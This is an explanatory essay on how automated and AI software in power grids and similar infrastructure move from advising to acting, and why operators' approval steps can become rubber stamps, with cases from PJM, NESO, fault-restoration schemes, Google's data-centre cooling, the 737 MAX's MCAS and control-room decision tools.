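# How Automated Systems Gain Decision Authority in Critical Infrastructure, and Why Operators Defer to Them

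## How power grids are run and how automated authority is graded

An electric power grid must always produce almost exactly as much power as its customers use, without loading its lines so heavily that they overheat. Control room operators monitor and direct the grid in real time, and they rely heavily on software to do it. Much of that software only reports or recommends, but some of it has opened switches and adjusted power stations without human involvement for decades. Railways, air traffic control and other essential services rely on a similar mix of advisory and automatic software.

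When a person approves what a machine proposes, the person formally makes the decision, but may have little basis for it. *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a set of slides by Kroposki from the US government's National Laboratory of the Rockies, describes a possible case. An operator facing a disturbance asks an AI assistant to check the alarms and run simulations. The assistant returns a series of yes-or-no prompts: restart the data link to some substations that have stopped reporting, re-run the power flow calculation, and redispatch the generators because frequency is falling. The operator approves each with the same keystroke, even though restarting a link only restores some measurements, while redispatching changes how much power the stations produce. Kroposki also writes that such a tool would have to handle floods of 1,000 alarms an hour. During such a flood, an operator may have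 no independent way to work out whether "yes" is right.

Decision authority is the power to decide what happens, whether held by rule or in practice because nobody objects. A system's remit is the tasks, equipment, conditions and actions that this power covers. The yes-or-no prompt is an approval step, where a person must accept a proposal before it takes effect.

### An ordinary day

A day ahead, grid planners forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms and choose which power stations should be ready to run. They also account for maintenance, which has usually been scheduled by then. A crew replacing insulators needs the line switched off, sometimes for days, and a grid with one line out is less able to withstand another failure.

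On the day itself, sensors at substations report voltages, power flows and the positions of circuit breakers (switches that can interrupt a heavy current) every few seconds. The readings are noisy, some are missing, and now and then two of them contradict each other. The state estimator, a program that infers the network's condition, turns them into one consistent picture. In its standard form it looks for the set of voltages x, across the whole network, that minimises

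Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) is what that instrument ought to show if x were true, and σᵢ is the instrument's typical error. Good instruments therefore count for more than poor ones, and a reading that fits badly stands out as suspect. The later calculations start from this estimate. If the model has a breaker closed when it is really open, they all start from the wrong network.

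Contingency analysis takes the estimate and simulates failures of lines, generators and other components one at a time, to check whether the grid would stay within its limits. Engineers write N for the grid with everything in service and N−1 for the grid after any single loss. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 megawatts and each is carrying 600. If one tripped, the other would have to carry about 1,200. The grid therefore fails the N−1 test, and the operator has a problem to solve even though every reading is still normal. Real cases are more complicated because voltage and stability, as well as heat, limit the flow.

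Dispatch means deciding which power sources run, and at what output, to meet demand within network limits. Software does most of the calculation, searching for the cheapest combination of outputs that covers demand plus losses and keeps each line within its rating. In many markets, it does this every five minutes. When contingency analysis finds an overload that the plan did not account for, operators can redispatch by having a power station on one side of the bottleneck produce more and one on the other side produce less. They can also reroute power by switching lines, cut consumption by a few percent or draw on batteries.

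Human operators still largely choose among these remedies themselves, at least in the European control rooms that researchers have described. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) drew on workshops with the transmission companies RTE of France and TenneT of the Netherlands, among others. It describes engineers who explore solutions by hand, check them in simulation and rely on experience, with little automated assistance. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) gave nearly the same account from inside RTE five years earlier. Marot is an author of both papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent teams. Still, it suggests that in at least one large company the search for a remedy had changed little, while computers ran the calculations around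 it.

Operators have limited time to make these decisions. Mussi and colleagues use the term "last time to decide" for the latest moment at which an action can begin and still work, which is the deadline minus the action's lead time. In an invented example, a line overloads at 14:00 and will disconnect automatically at 14:20. Switching another line takes two minutes, so the operator has until 14:18 to decide on it. The operator must decide by 14:05 to start a power station that takes fifteen minutes, and a station that takes three hours can't help unless somebody started it that morning. The last time to decide also limits what an approval step can achieve. If a proposal to start the fifteen-minute station reaches the operator at 14:04, the operator has one minute to check it.

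After choosing a remedy, the operator sends instructions by telephone or data link to power stations, neighbouring control rooms and field crews, the technicians who inspect, switch and repair equipment on site. A crew at a switch can see the equipment itself but not the flows on the rest of the network, while control room staff see the switch mainly as a symbol on a screen.

### What machines already decide

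Two kinds of automation have long acted on the grid without a person approving each action. Protective relays are the faster of the two. A relay measures the current and voltage on a piece of equipment and compares them with settings that an engineer chose in advance. If a tree falls on a line and the current jumps, the relay trips the breaker, often in under a tenth of a second, which is too fast for anyone to approve the trip first.

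Automatic generation control works over seconds. It keeps supply and demand in step across one operator's area by computing an error and nudging power stations until the error shrinks:

error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is a constant that converts a frequency deviation into megawatts. If exports are 40 megawatts under schedule, frequency is 0.02 hertz low, and B is 1,000 megawatts per hertz, the error is −40 − 20 = −60 megawatts. The system then signals for about 60 megawatts more output.

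The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function "formerly carried out by a human". This definition fits generation control well, because station staff once held frequency by hand. It fits relays less well, because people could never do much of what relays do. A control room with enough people could therefore take back authority over generation and return to adjusting generators by telephone, but it could not take over from the relays, however many people it had.

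Relays and generation control have narrow remits and follow rules that an engineer can read. Anyone with a relay's settings can work out beforehand what it should do at a given current. Training a machine learning model adjusts a large number of numerical parameters until the outputs fit past data, and no line in the model's file states when it recommends switching a given substation. Retraining on newer data can also change its recommendations in situations that nobody had in mind at the time.

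Fixed rules can surprise people too, as when a string of relays, each acting correctly on its own settings, disconnects one line after another. And "AI" on the grid doesn't always mean a learned model. Expert systems, which Kroposki dates to the 1980s, imitate a specialist through if-then rules that are as readable as a relay setting, though much longer.

It is hard to predict how well a learned model will perform in unfamiliar conditions. During the Texas cold spell of February 2021, by Kroposki's figures, demand peaked at 69 gigawatts, against 57 in a typical winter and 67 in the extreme-winter case. An overcurrent relay applies the same threshold on such a day as on any other, though that threshold may no longer be appropriate. A model trained on ordinary winters may or may not perform well on such a day, and its record in those winters is not enough to tell. Kroposki identifies emergency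 operation as the part of the job where operators most need assistance. That seems right given the alarm floods, but it is also when operators have the least time to check the assistance they get.

### Stages and levels

Engineers and psychologists have tried to put such arrangements on a common footing by grading the degree of automation, meaning how much of the work of sensing, analysing, deciding and acting a system does in place of a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide that work into four stages. Each has a familiar counterpart on the grid:

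- Acquiring information: the telemetry system that collects readings from substations.
- Analysing it: contingency analysis.
- Selecting a decision: dispatch software, which picks a set of generator outputs.
- Acting: automatic generation control, which sends the signals that move the generators.

Some grid systems don't fit neatly into a single stage. A state estimator both cleans up readings and draws inferences from them, so it belongs to both acquisition and analysis. Generation control senses, calculates and selects an action automatically before carrying it out, though only within one narrow task.

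The stages describe what kind of work a machine does, while a separate scale describes how far it goes before a person comes in. The scale dates from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. A person steering an arm on the seabed, like an operator in a control room, works through sensors and cannot go and look. The version of the scale that later writers usually cite has ten levels.

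| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists the full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
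| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer selects to |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person |

An operator who searches by hand for a way to relieve an overloaded line is at level 1 for that choice, even if simulations inform it. Mussi and colleagues describe an assistant that would recommend remedies for congestion, which belongs around level 3 or 4. Kroposki's yes-or-no prompts are at level 5, and a relay that trips automatically and then appears as an alarm is at level 7.

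The step from level 5 to level 6 deserves more attention than its place in the middle of the table suggests. If the operator is on the telephone and misses the prompt, the system takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. The software and the screen may be identical at both levels, apart from a countdown.

The scale's main weakness is that one system can be at several levels at once. A control room assistant might sort incoming alarms and hide those it ranks as trivial, run contingency studies by itself, and recommend a single remedy while leaving the switching to the operator. It is at level 4 for the remedy but level 9 for the alarms, because the operator learns of a hidden alarm only if the program selects it for display. A vendor could truthfully give either number, and the lower one would be more reassuring. Yet the hidden alarms may affect the outcome more than the recommendation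 does, because the operator can question only what the program displays.

A single system can also have more than one level of authority, depending on how it is set. Mussi and colleagues describe a proposed air traffic system that predicts when controllers should split or merge sectors of airspace and puts its plans into effect "either as recommendations or automatically".

Rating each of the four stages separately, as Parasuraman and colleagues do, removes much of the first confusion. The assistant rates high on acquisition and analysis and low on action, so a buyer or regulator can see at which stages the machine has more control than the operator. These ratings still describe the design, and people may not work as the design assumes. If an operator accepts every proposal within two seconds, a system rated at level 5 is in practice closer to level 7, except that the operator still has to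 click.

### Terms for error and trust

Researchers have separate names for the ways that extra click can stop working as a check. Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its risks warrant, so that its failures go unnoticed. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, it appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as they normally do in a busy control room. An operator who checks a reliable system at a sensible rate will still miss the occasional fault, so a missed fault does not by itself prove complacency.

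Automation bias is giving a system's output more weight than the available evidence justifies. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on studies that included simulated flight tasks, distinguishes two errors that can result. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, such as overlooking a sagging voltage that set off no alarm. A commission error is acting on a system's wrong advice, such as opening a healthy line because the system has misidentified the faulty one. Skitka's definition of commission errors includes both people who never check the other instruments and people who check them, see a contradiction and follow the system anyway. Extra time to check might help an operator who would otherwise skip the instruments, but it is less clear whether it would help one who has already read and discounted them.

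Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It distinguishes trust from reliance, which is behaviour. An operator who has no time to do anything else may rely on a tool without trusting it. Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and how reliable the system is in the current conditions. Trust beyond what the system can do is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. An operator whose trust in a demand forecast is well calibrated on a mild day in May may, with no change of attitude, overtrust it in an ice storm.

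## How a system moves from giving advice to taking action

A level of trust that was appropriate when a system only gave advice may be too high once the system can act. The shift from advising to acting often happens in steps so small that nobody reconsiders how much to trust the system.

A utility owns several thousand transformers, which raise or lower voltage so that power can pass between parts of the grid. It buys software that reads sensors for signs of trouble, such as overheating or gases dissolved in the insulating oil. The software makes 10,000 recommendations a year, or 40 per working day, while the field crews have time for about 6,000 jobs. Over several years its role grows:

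| Step | What changes | Who agrees | Evidence used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flags faults | An engineer reads each alert and decides what to do | Maintenance manager | The software caught most past failures in old data |
| 2. Ranks jobs | Planners work down a list until the crews' time runs out | The planners, informally | Engineers found most alerts useful |
| 3. Recommends jobs | Each proposal names a task and a date, and a planner accepts or rejects it | Head of planning | Top-ranked jobs usually turned up real wear |
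| 4. Schedules jobs unless someone objects | A job goes ahead if no planner objects within five days | Head of planning, to clear a backlog | Planners accepted 97% of recommendations |
| 5. Issues work orders | Crews get instructions straight from the software | Operations director, during an upgrade | Planners objected to only 1% of scheduled jobs |
| 6. Switches equipment out of service | The software opens the breakers that isolate a transformer | Control room manager | A year of work orders without a serious incident |

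The software already has a good deal of authority at step 2, when it ranks the jobs. The crews can do only 6,000 of the 10,000 jobs, so the ranking determines which 4,000 are left undone. No manager formally gave the software that decision, and the planners would probably tell an auditor that they still choose the jobs.

The 97% acceptance rate used to justify step 4 means that planners still rejected 300 recommendations a year. Bad jobs that needed a planner's approval under step 3 now go ahead unless a planner objects. A year later, objections have fallen to 1%, or 100 jobs. The software may have improved, or planners may have stopped reading the recommendations and let through 200 jobs they would once have rejected. The objection rate would be the same in either case, yet the operations director uses it to justify step 5.

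The evidence for step 6 is the weakest because it comes from a different task. During the year of trouble-free work orders, control room operators still decided when each transformer could safely come out of service. They ran contingency analysis first and sometimes made the crew wait. The year therefore tested whether the software picks sensible jobs, but hardly tested whether it can pick a safe time to switch. Mistakes at this step are also more serious than at step 1, where a false alarm took up part of an engineer's morning. Removing a transformer at the wrong time could overload the one beside it and black out a town.

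Adding new actions is the most visible way to widen the software's remit, but a utility can also widen it in other ways. Suppose the software may schedule a job by itself only when it estimates the chance of a fault at over 90%, which covers 2,000 jobs a year. Changing that one setting to 70% might raise the number to 5,000. The utility might also extend the software to another manufacturer's transformers, or to circuit breakers, on which nobody has tested it. It might cut the time for objections from five days to one, so that a planner who is off sick for a day would miss the chance to object to that day's jobs. And it might start to count silence as consent, as it did at step 4. These changes compound. With both the lower threshold and the shorter deadline, planners would have 20 jobs a day to review instead of 8, and one day instead of five to object to each.

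### When a person approves but the software decides

Formal authority can stay with the person the rules name while practical authority shifts to the software. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grid, addressed this problem in a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations. The paper distinguishes modes of operation by the operator's role and describes how approval can decay into quick button-pressing. The official mode doesn't change when that happens, so an auditor who read only the procedure would miss it. NERC's survey for the paper had 47 industry respondents, too few to establish how common any practice is among the hundreds of organisations that run parts of the North American grid.

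Dispatch at PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen US states and Washington, D.C., gives an idea of how much a person can check. Every five minutes, PJM's software calculates new generator outputs for ten minutes ahead. *Education* (Shah, 2024), a set of PJM training slides, allows about a minute and a half for the software to solve its cases and about two minutes for review. At 288 runs a day, review takes more than nine hours across the shifts.

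Dispatchers can't redo the calculation in two minutes. They generally judge from experience whether the outputs make sense, according to Baizman's *Five Minute Dispatch and Pricing* (2019). They look for unusually high or low values, data alarms, and odd prices that may come from bad input data, and they compare generation totals with the active network limits. The slides also list about 2.5 seconds "to approve". This probably describes the computer's part rather than the dispatcher's review, because it appears among software timings, next to the time for drawing results on the screen.

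At PJM, signals go out to generators only after a dispatcher approves the calculated solution. Monitoring Analytics (2019), the independent monitor of PJM's market, notes that only some solved cases are approved. PJM's tariff (PJM, 2022) includes a rule for restarting the calculation after a period in which staff could not approve a solution. Signals go out about ten seconds after approval (PJM, 2024), which leaves the dispatcher almost no time to reconsider.

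Shah gives an example of an error that a plausibility check could easily miss. A solar farm's offer lists a maximum of 100 megawatts, but the farm is producing only 50. A line is overloaded, and more output from the farm would relieve it. The dispatch software instructs the farm to produce 100 megawatts, counts the extra 50 as relief, and treats the overload as solved in its next run. The instruction looks normal on the approval screen, but the extra power never arrives. The dispatcher discovers the mistake afterwards from a separate monitoring system, whose measurements don't depend on the dispatch software and still show the overload, and has to find another source by hand.

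Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) now lets its engineers approve many instructions at once. Its control room pays power stations and batteries to change their output at short notice, through a market called the balancing mechanism. Modo Energy's *Balancing Mechanism* (2024) reports that engineers sent these instructions by hand until 12 December 2023, when a function called bulk dispatch started for batteries and for units under 50 megawatts. An optimiser now assembles a set of instructions, and engineers can either send it or change it. Bukhsh, a specialist whom Utility Week interviewed, said engineers can "pick out some of the units and re-run the programme". Bukhsh also described the usual case: "They just need to sense check that everything looks okay."

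The operator, then called National Grid ESO, had good reasons for doing this. It said that sending many instructions in one step would ease the control room's workload. Before the launch, NESO calculated that dispatch capability would rise by 550%, so an engineer who could send 10 instructions in a given time would be able to send 65. The same engineer probably could not examine 65 as closely as 10. The engineer's formal authority is unchanged, since someone must still press the button for every instruction, but the optimiser now makes most of the choices.

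Battery owners have pressed for further change, complaining of "skips", in which the control room picks a more expensive unit when a cheaper one could have done the job. Leading developers signed an open letter about skips in 2024. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) puts the average skip rate for batteries at 38% in the first half of 2026, down from 49% a year earlier. The optimiser may account for some of the drop, but the two averages can't show how much. Some skips are correct, because engineers have to allow for network limits and unavailable units.

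According to Modo Energy's *NESO Roadmap 2026*, NESO planned for engineers to set the limits for a congested part of the network from April 2026 and for the optimiser to decide dispatch within them, with less manual intervention. NESO's 2026 plans for the platform also include instructions for all zones and a first phase of national optimisation. These changes would extend the platform's remit to more equipment and move engineers from choosing units to setting limits. That may well be a better use of an engineer's time, provided that the engineer can tell when a limit is wrong.

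### Removing the approval step

Several utilities no longer require an operator to approve fault restoration. When a tree brings down part of a feeder, a line that carries power to a neighbourhood, everyone beyond the break can lose power. Automatic restoration software locates the fault and opens a switch on either side of it. It then closes a link to a neighbouring feeder, so that customers beyond the damaged section get their power back before a crew arrives. The software can carry out these steps by itself or wait for an operator to approve them.

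In at least one commercial product, a single setting determines whether the system gives advice or takes action. Oracle's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Timeline* shows the switching sequence starting about 25 seconds into the process in automatic mode, while in manual mode an operator has to start it.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) describes three modes that NSTAR Electric, which served the Boston area, went through in order. In the first, operators worked out and controlled the switching themselves. In the second, the computer worked out the sequence and an operator validated it before any switching took place. In the third, the software acted alone. NSTAR tested all 166 of its restoration loops in the second mode and moved them to the third in 2013.

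The same report compares the modes across five utilities, using 266 restoration events between April 2013 and March 2014. The reductions are relative to an estimate of what would have happened without the technology.

| | Operator validates | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time to act | Five minutes or more | Under one minute |
| Reduction in customers interrupted | 35% | 55% |
| Reduction in customer minutes of interruption | 47% | 53% |

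The 20-point gap in customers interrupted partly reflects how the industry counts outages. An outage has to last five minutes to qualify as a sustained interruption, so a household whose power returns after one minute is left out of the figures. The gap in customer minutes is only six points, and neither measure counts switching errors. Some of the difference may also come from the networks themselves, since CenterPoint Energy in Houston required validation throughout, while Duke Energy, Pepco Holdings and Southern Company ran automatic schemes on their own networks.

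Waiting for an operator probably prolongs some outages. Power that could return in under a minute stays off until someone reads the proposal, and on a stormy night that person may have a dozen others to read. Across both modes, the department estimates that the technology saved customers about 38 million minutes of interruption in the year. Anyone who wants to keep an approval step should be able to say which errors it is likely to catch, and whether catching them is worth the longer outages. Automation can also be more honest. If operators approve everything within seconds, the approval step adds delay and makes it look as though someone is checking. A utility that admits the software is deciding can at least test it and limit it accordingly.

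There is less agreement on how much testing is enough. CenterPoint planned to move from validation to full automation, but wanted more experience first and meant to begin with a limited number of substations. DTE, a Michigan utility, has moved even more gradually. According to DISTRIBUTECH's *Pioneering ADMS-FLISR Validation* (2026), DTE began a five-year programme in 2023 to cover all 3,300 of its feeders. By February 2026 the software was locating faults automatically but only advising on how to isolate them, with advice on restoration to come later. DTE checks the software against real faults and counts a location as accurate if it is within 800 feet of the fault or in the same protection zone. When the software fails, engineers work out whether the cause was the network model, the measurements, a field device or the algorithm.

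DTE's evidence for each stage therefore concerns the task at that stage, unlike the evidence for step 6 in the transformer example. But utilities largely have to set their own tests. In T&D World's *Real-Time Grid Automation Vs. Power Interruptions*, a specialist named Deaver says that no standardised performance tests exist for these systems, and describes work on a testing framework at EPRI, an electricity industry research institute.

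Cooling a data centre means adjusting pumps, chillers and cooling towers that affect one another in complicated ways. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks that learned from past sensor readings to predict energy efficiency and recommend settings. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommendations would stay within limits. In a trial at a live Google data centre, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40%.

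By 2018 Google's AI was setting data centre cooling equipment itself, partly at the request of the operators whose approval it no longer needed. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators found carrying out the AI's recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and "they wanted to know whether we could achieve similar energy savings without manual implementation". The new system read the sensors and chose actions every five minutes, a pace that would have exhausted anyone entering the settings by hand.

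Google added protections when it removed the approval step. The system discarded low-confidence actions, and software at the site checked the rest against its own limits. Operators could turn off AI control at any time, and ordinary rules would take over. Google also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it might have used and accepted smaller savings as a result. Savings rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months. Gamble and Gao wrote that the boundaries would expand as the technology matured.

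Those savings are evidence that the AI is good at saving energy within the narrow range. They are much weaker evidence that it would be safe in a wider one, where by design it has had little chance to act. Unlike control room operators with an overloaded line, Google's operators had a working set of rules to return to.

### Authority that outgrew its safety assessment

The worst failure of this kind on record involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX. This software pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. The early version activated only at high speed, when sensors indicated both a steep angle to the oncoming air and a high g-force. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

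In 2016, after flight tests showed unsatisfactory handling at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight. It raised the limit on stabilizer movement to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original, and dropped the g-force condition. A single sensor could now activate MCAS, which could act again after the pilots had corrected it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, concluded in 2019 that the safety assessments had not consistently kept up with the changes. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

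MCAS is much better evidence about how a system's powers are expanded than about operators who click "yes" too quickly, because it followed fixed rules and never asked for approval. Boeing kept the software's name and basic purpose but changed the conditions in which it could act, the evidence it needed and the size of its action. An assessment of the original version could not cover all three changes. The transformer utility would make a similar mistake if it lowered a threshold, added a new type of equipment and kept citing its original tests.

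### How far AI has got in control rooms

Most of the grid software described so far is not what people now usually mean by AI. Restoration schemes largely follow rules, and PJM and NESO use optimisers for dispatch. Control rooms have mostly used learned models as sources of information, and there is little public evidence of one switching transmission lines or setting generator outputs on its own authority.

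But a model can influence such decisions without that authority. Baizman's 2019 slides list a neural network's demand forecast, refreshed every five minutes, among the inputs to PJM's dispatch. Dispatchers can add a correction to the demand figure and reject the resulting dispatch, but they review the finished solution. If the forecast is slightly too low, each generator's output may look reasonable even though the total is too low.

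*Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a presentation from the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas under NERC, lists similar uses: demand forecasting, drone inspection of lines, monitoring of trees near lines, and estimates of how much current a line can carry in the day's weather. Dziho calls AI a tool and "not a replacement for engineers or operators", and a diagram in the slides shows an operator reviewing each prediction before anyone makes a decision.

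Dziho also built a small demonstration model to predict which points on a network were at risk of voltage trouble. It found 16 of the 21 that were at risk and raised 2 false alarms. That could be useful as an extra prompt for an operator who is watching the voltages anyway, but an operator who used the same model to decide where to look would miss nearly a quarter of the points at risk.

Grid operators and their suppliers are working on tools that would play a more direct part in operating decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes tools that could give operators real-time recommendations. EPRI (2026) presents an application that lets users ask a language model about alarms and operating data in ordinary English. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, has announced a partnership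 with Microsoft to use AI in market operations and system planning (RTO Insider, *artificial intelligence (AI)*, January 2026). *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, July 2026) reported that the US Department of Energy was funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. In Britain, NESO says its Volta programme "aims to revolutionise the operation of our control room". None of these plans, prototypes and offers of support gives an automated system the authority to make decisions.

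NERC has published no obvious successor to its 2024 white paper. Much of its later AI-related work concerns data centres as customers. *NERC Large Load Actions* (Lauby, 2026) lists a task force, an incident review, a white paper, an alert and a draft guideline between October 2024 and November 2025, all about the risks of very large electricity users.

Wilden (2026) reported in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities were using AI in October 2026 to prioritise maintenance and forecast demand, but that outputs that were uneven or that nobody could audit were holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards which data an AI system had used or how it had arrived at a given action. That is a modest problem while an engineer reads every alert. But a utility deciding whether to let the software schedule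 jobs or issue work orders could count how often people had accepted the software's advice, but could not find out why its mistakes had happened.

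## What operators can check and what a good record proves

How often people accept a system's advice is a poor measure of how good the advice is. Judging the advice requires checking it, which is much easier for some decisions than for others.

| Decision | When someone can check it | What they can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Rerouting power by switching at a substation | Beforehand, if there is time | A simulation run by a separate program |
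| Tripping a line in under a tenth of a second | Only afterwards | Recordings of the fault |
| Forecasting tomorrow's demand | Once tomorrow is over | Metered demand |
| Replacing a part before it fails | Possibly never | Very little, because the part is gone |

A relay trips too fast for anyone to review the decision first, so engineers check the relay in advance, for example by feeding it a test current to see whether it operates. A learned model that acted as fast would also need checking in advance, but engineers would have no readable settings to go by.

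Forecasts give much better feedback. A model that forecasts demand for every hour gets 8,760 scores a year, enough to show whether it does badly on holidays or in cold weather. But an operator relying on this evening's forecast still can't tell whether that forecast is inaccurate.

Operators also have less time for a check as a decision approaches. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked operators at the Dutch grid company TenneT to think aloud as they worked. The day before, operators have time to explore but face uncertain forecasts. Closer to real time, there is less uncertainty but more time pressure. Operators therefore seldom have both good data and time for a long check.

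### What a simulation leaves out

Switching proposals are among the easiest decisions to check because a program can calculate the new power flows before anyone touches the equipment. For example, opening a coupler, a switch that joins two sections of a substation, sends power along different lines and may relieve an overloaded one.

The fast way to do this is the "DC" approximation, which despite its name describes an alternating-current grid. It assumes normal voltage everywhere, so the flow on a line between points i and j is simply

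flow = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / x

where θ is the angle of the voltage wave at each end and x is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. The full AC calculation also works out the voltages, and takes much longer.

A plan that passes the DC test overloads no line in the model, even after any of the single failures tested. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) caution in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* that a pass does not establish that the plan works in the full AC calculation, leaves enough voltage margin, keeps the grid stable, or respects the limits of the protection equipment. Their method also treats forecasts of supply and demand as certain.

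Checking a proposal also can't reveal a better one that the software never found. Groeneveld and colleagues compared two ways of searching for switching plans on data from one highly congested day on TenneT's Dutch grid. An exact search found 83 best trade-offs between line loading and the amount and complexity of switching. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly mutates and recombines its better plans, found 9 of them. It found no plan that cleared every overload, although the exact search found some that did so with little switching. An operator who saw only the evolutionary search's list could check every plan on it correctly, still wrongly conclude that switching couldn't solve the problem, and pay power stations to change their output instead.

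Experienced operators can also have good reasons to reject a plan that passes every simulation. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (2026), Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues showed operators proposed network layouts and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the reasons operators gave into constraints that software can apply.

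### Checks that share the system's data

A second program is a weak check if it uses the same faulty data as the first. If the control room's model shows an open breaker as closed, contingency analysis tests the optimiser's plan on the same incorrect model, and the plan may pass. Agreement between the two programs is good evidence that the optimiser calculated correctly, but it is not evidence that the breaker is closed.

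Suppose 1 out of every 1,000 proposals contains a calculation error and 20 rest on wrong data. A second program using the same data could catch the calculation error but would miss the wrong data. A separate meter, a neighbouring control room's readings or a technician at the breaker might reveal some of the wrong data. PJM's dispatchers could discover the solar farm's missing 50 megawatts because their monitoring system had its own measurements.

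Old maintenance records raise a similar problem. In February 2026 the British energy regulator Ofgem brought an energy company and independent experts together to examine a planned generative AI system that would organise old equipment records and fill gaps in them, partly with synthetic data. Participants worried that synthetic data could create misplaced confidence, and wanted users to be able to tell authoritative records from AI inferences. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) summarises these views, which are not Ofgem's own position.

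Suppose a transformer has no recorded age, and the system enters an estimated date of 1974. The maintenance software then recommends replacing the transformer because it is old. A planner who looks up the record finds "1974" and approves the job, but this check doesn't confirm the transformer's age because the recorded date is only an estimate.

### What GridOptions shows operators

TenneT's GridOptions tool gives operators more to examine than a single recommendation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission company's control room. The tool's first version used search and optimisation rather than a learned model.

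*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes that version, which covered nine controllable substations in part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid. The tool runs the evening before the day being planned. It was designed to screen the possible layouts with fast DC calculations, combine the promising ones into plans for the whole day, and pick 20 to 30 plans that differ from one another. The simulator TenneT already uses in its operations then runs a full AC contingency analysis on each plan.

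Operators see a table with a row for each plan. For each hour, it shows the heaviest line loading, both with everything in service and after the worst single failure. It also shows how many substations would need switching. Operators can open the results for individual lines or a drawing of the switches that would change. A planner who saw only the question "Open coupler 3?" would have to find all of this elsewhere.

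In TenneT's first deployment, the tool tests a fixed shortlist of plans against each day's forecast, because the full search for new plans was slow and operators need time to understand an unfamiliar plan. TenneT updates the shortlist about once a month, after going through new plans with the operators. The tool probably misses the best plan on some days, but an operator on a busy evening only has to judge whether a familiar plan suits tomorrow, which is much easier than judging whether a new plan makes sense.

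The AC simulation does check the DC shortcuts, but both use the same day-ahead data, which Viebahn and colleagues describe as "usually flawed". They propose scoring the plans again against real-time data. That would help TenneT learn which plans hold up, but only after the operator has had to choose one.

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, all senior operators. Each worked through 11 set tasks in the control room and filled in a trust questionnaire. Task success averaged 90 out of 100 and trust 69. Three of the eight then worked more freely with the tool and rated its usability at about 92 and their workload at zero. The researchers had picked two of these three because they did so well on the set tasks.

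These are good scores for a screen layout, but we can learn almost nothing from them about whether operators would notice a bad plan, because the test didn't include one, as the paper acknowledges. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that showing evidence for and against several options reduces over-reliance, but this evaluation didn't test that.

### A recommender tested on one engineer

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tested the AI-Based Contingency Action Tool (ACAT), which recommends a single course of action. It uses a neural network to help find steps to clear the problems that contingency analysis identifies. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022) describes the trial, held in a replica control room over three part-days. One participant tackled seven scenarios on a standard test network, with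 and without ACAT.

In *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022) had one participant, a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities. They used only one person because of COVID precautions and the time the study demanded, and planned a larger study with several engineers.

The engineer was slower with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios and said that interpreting its advice took longer than solving the problem without it. ACAT identified places by number, while operators know substations by name. It was also too quick to recommend cutting off customers, which operators treat as a last resort. The engineer solved every scenario without cutting anyone off. In five scenarios the engineer trusted ACAT less than the written procedures on every measure.

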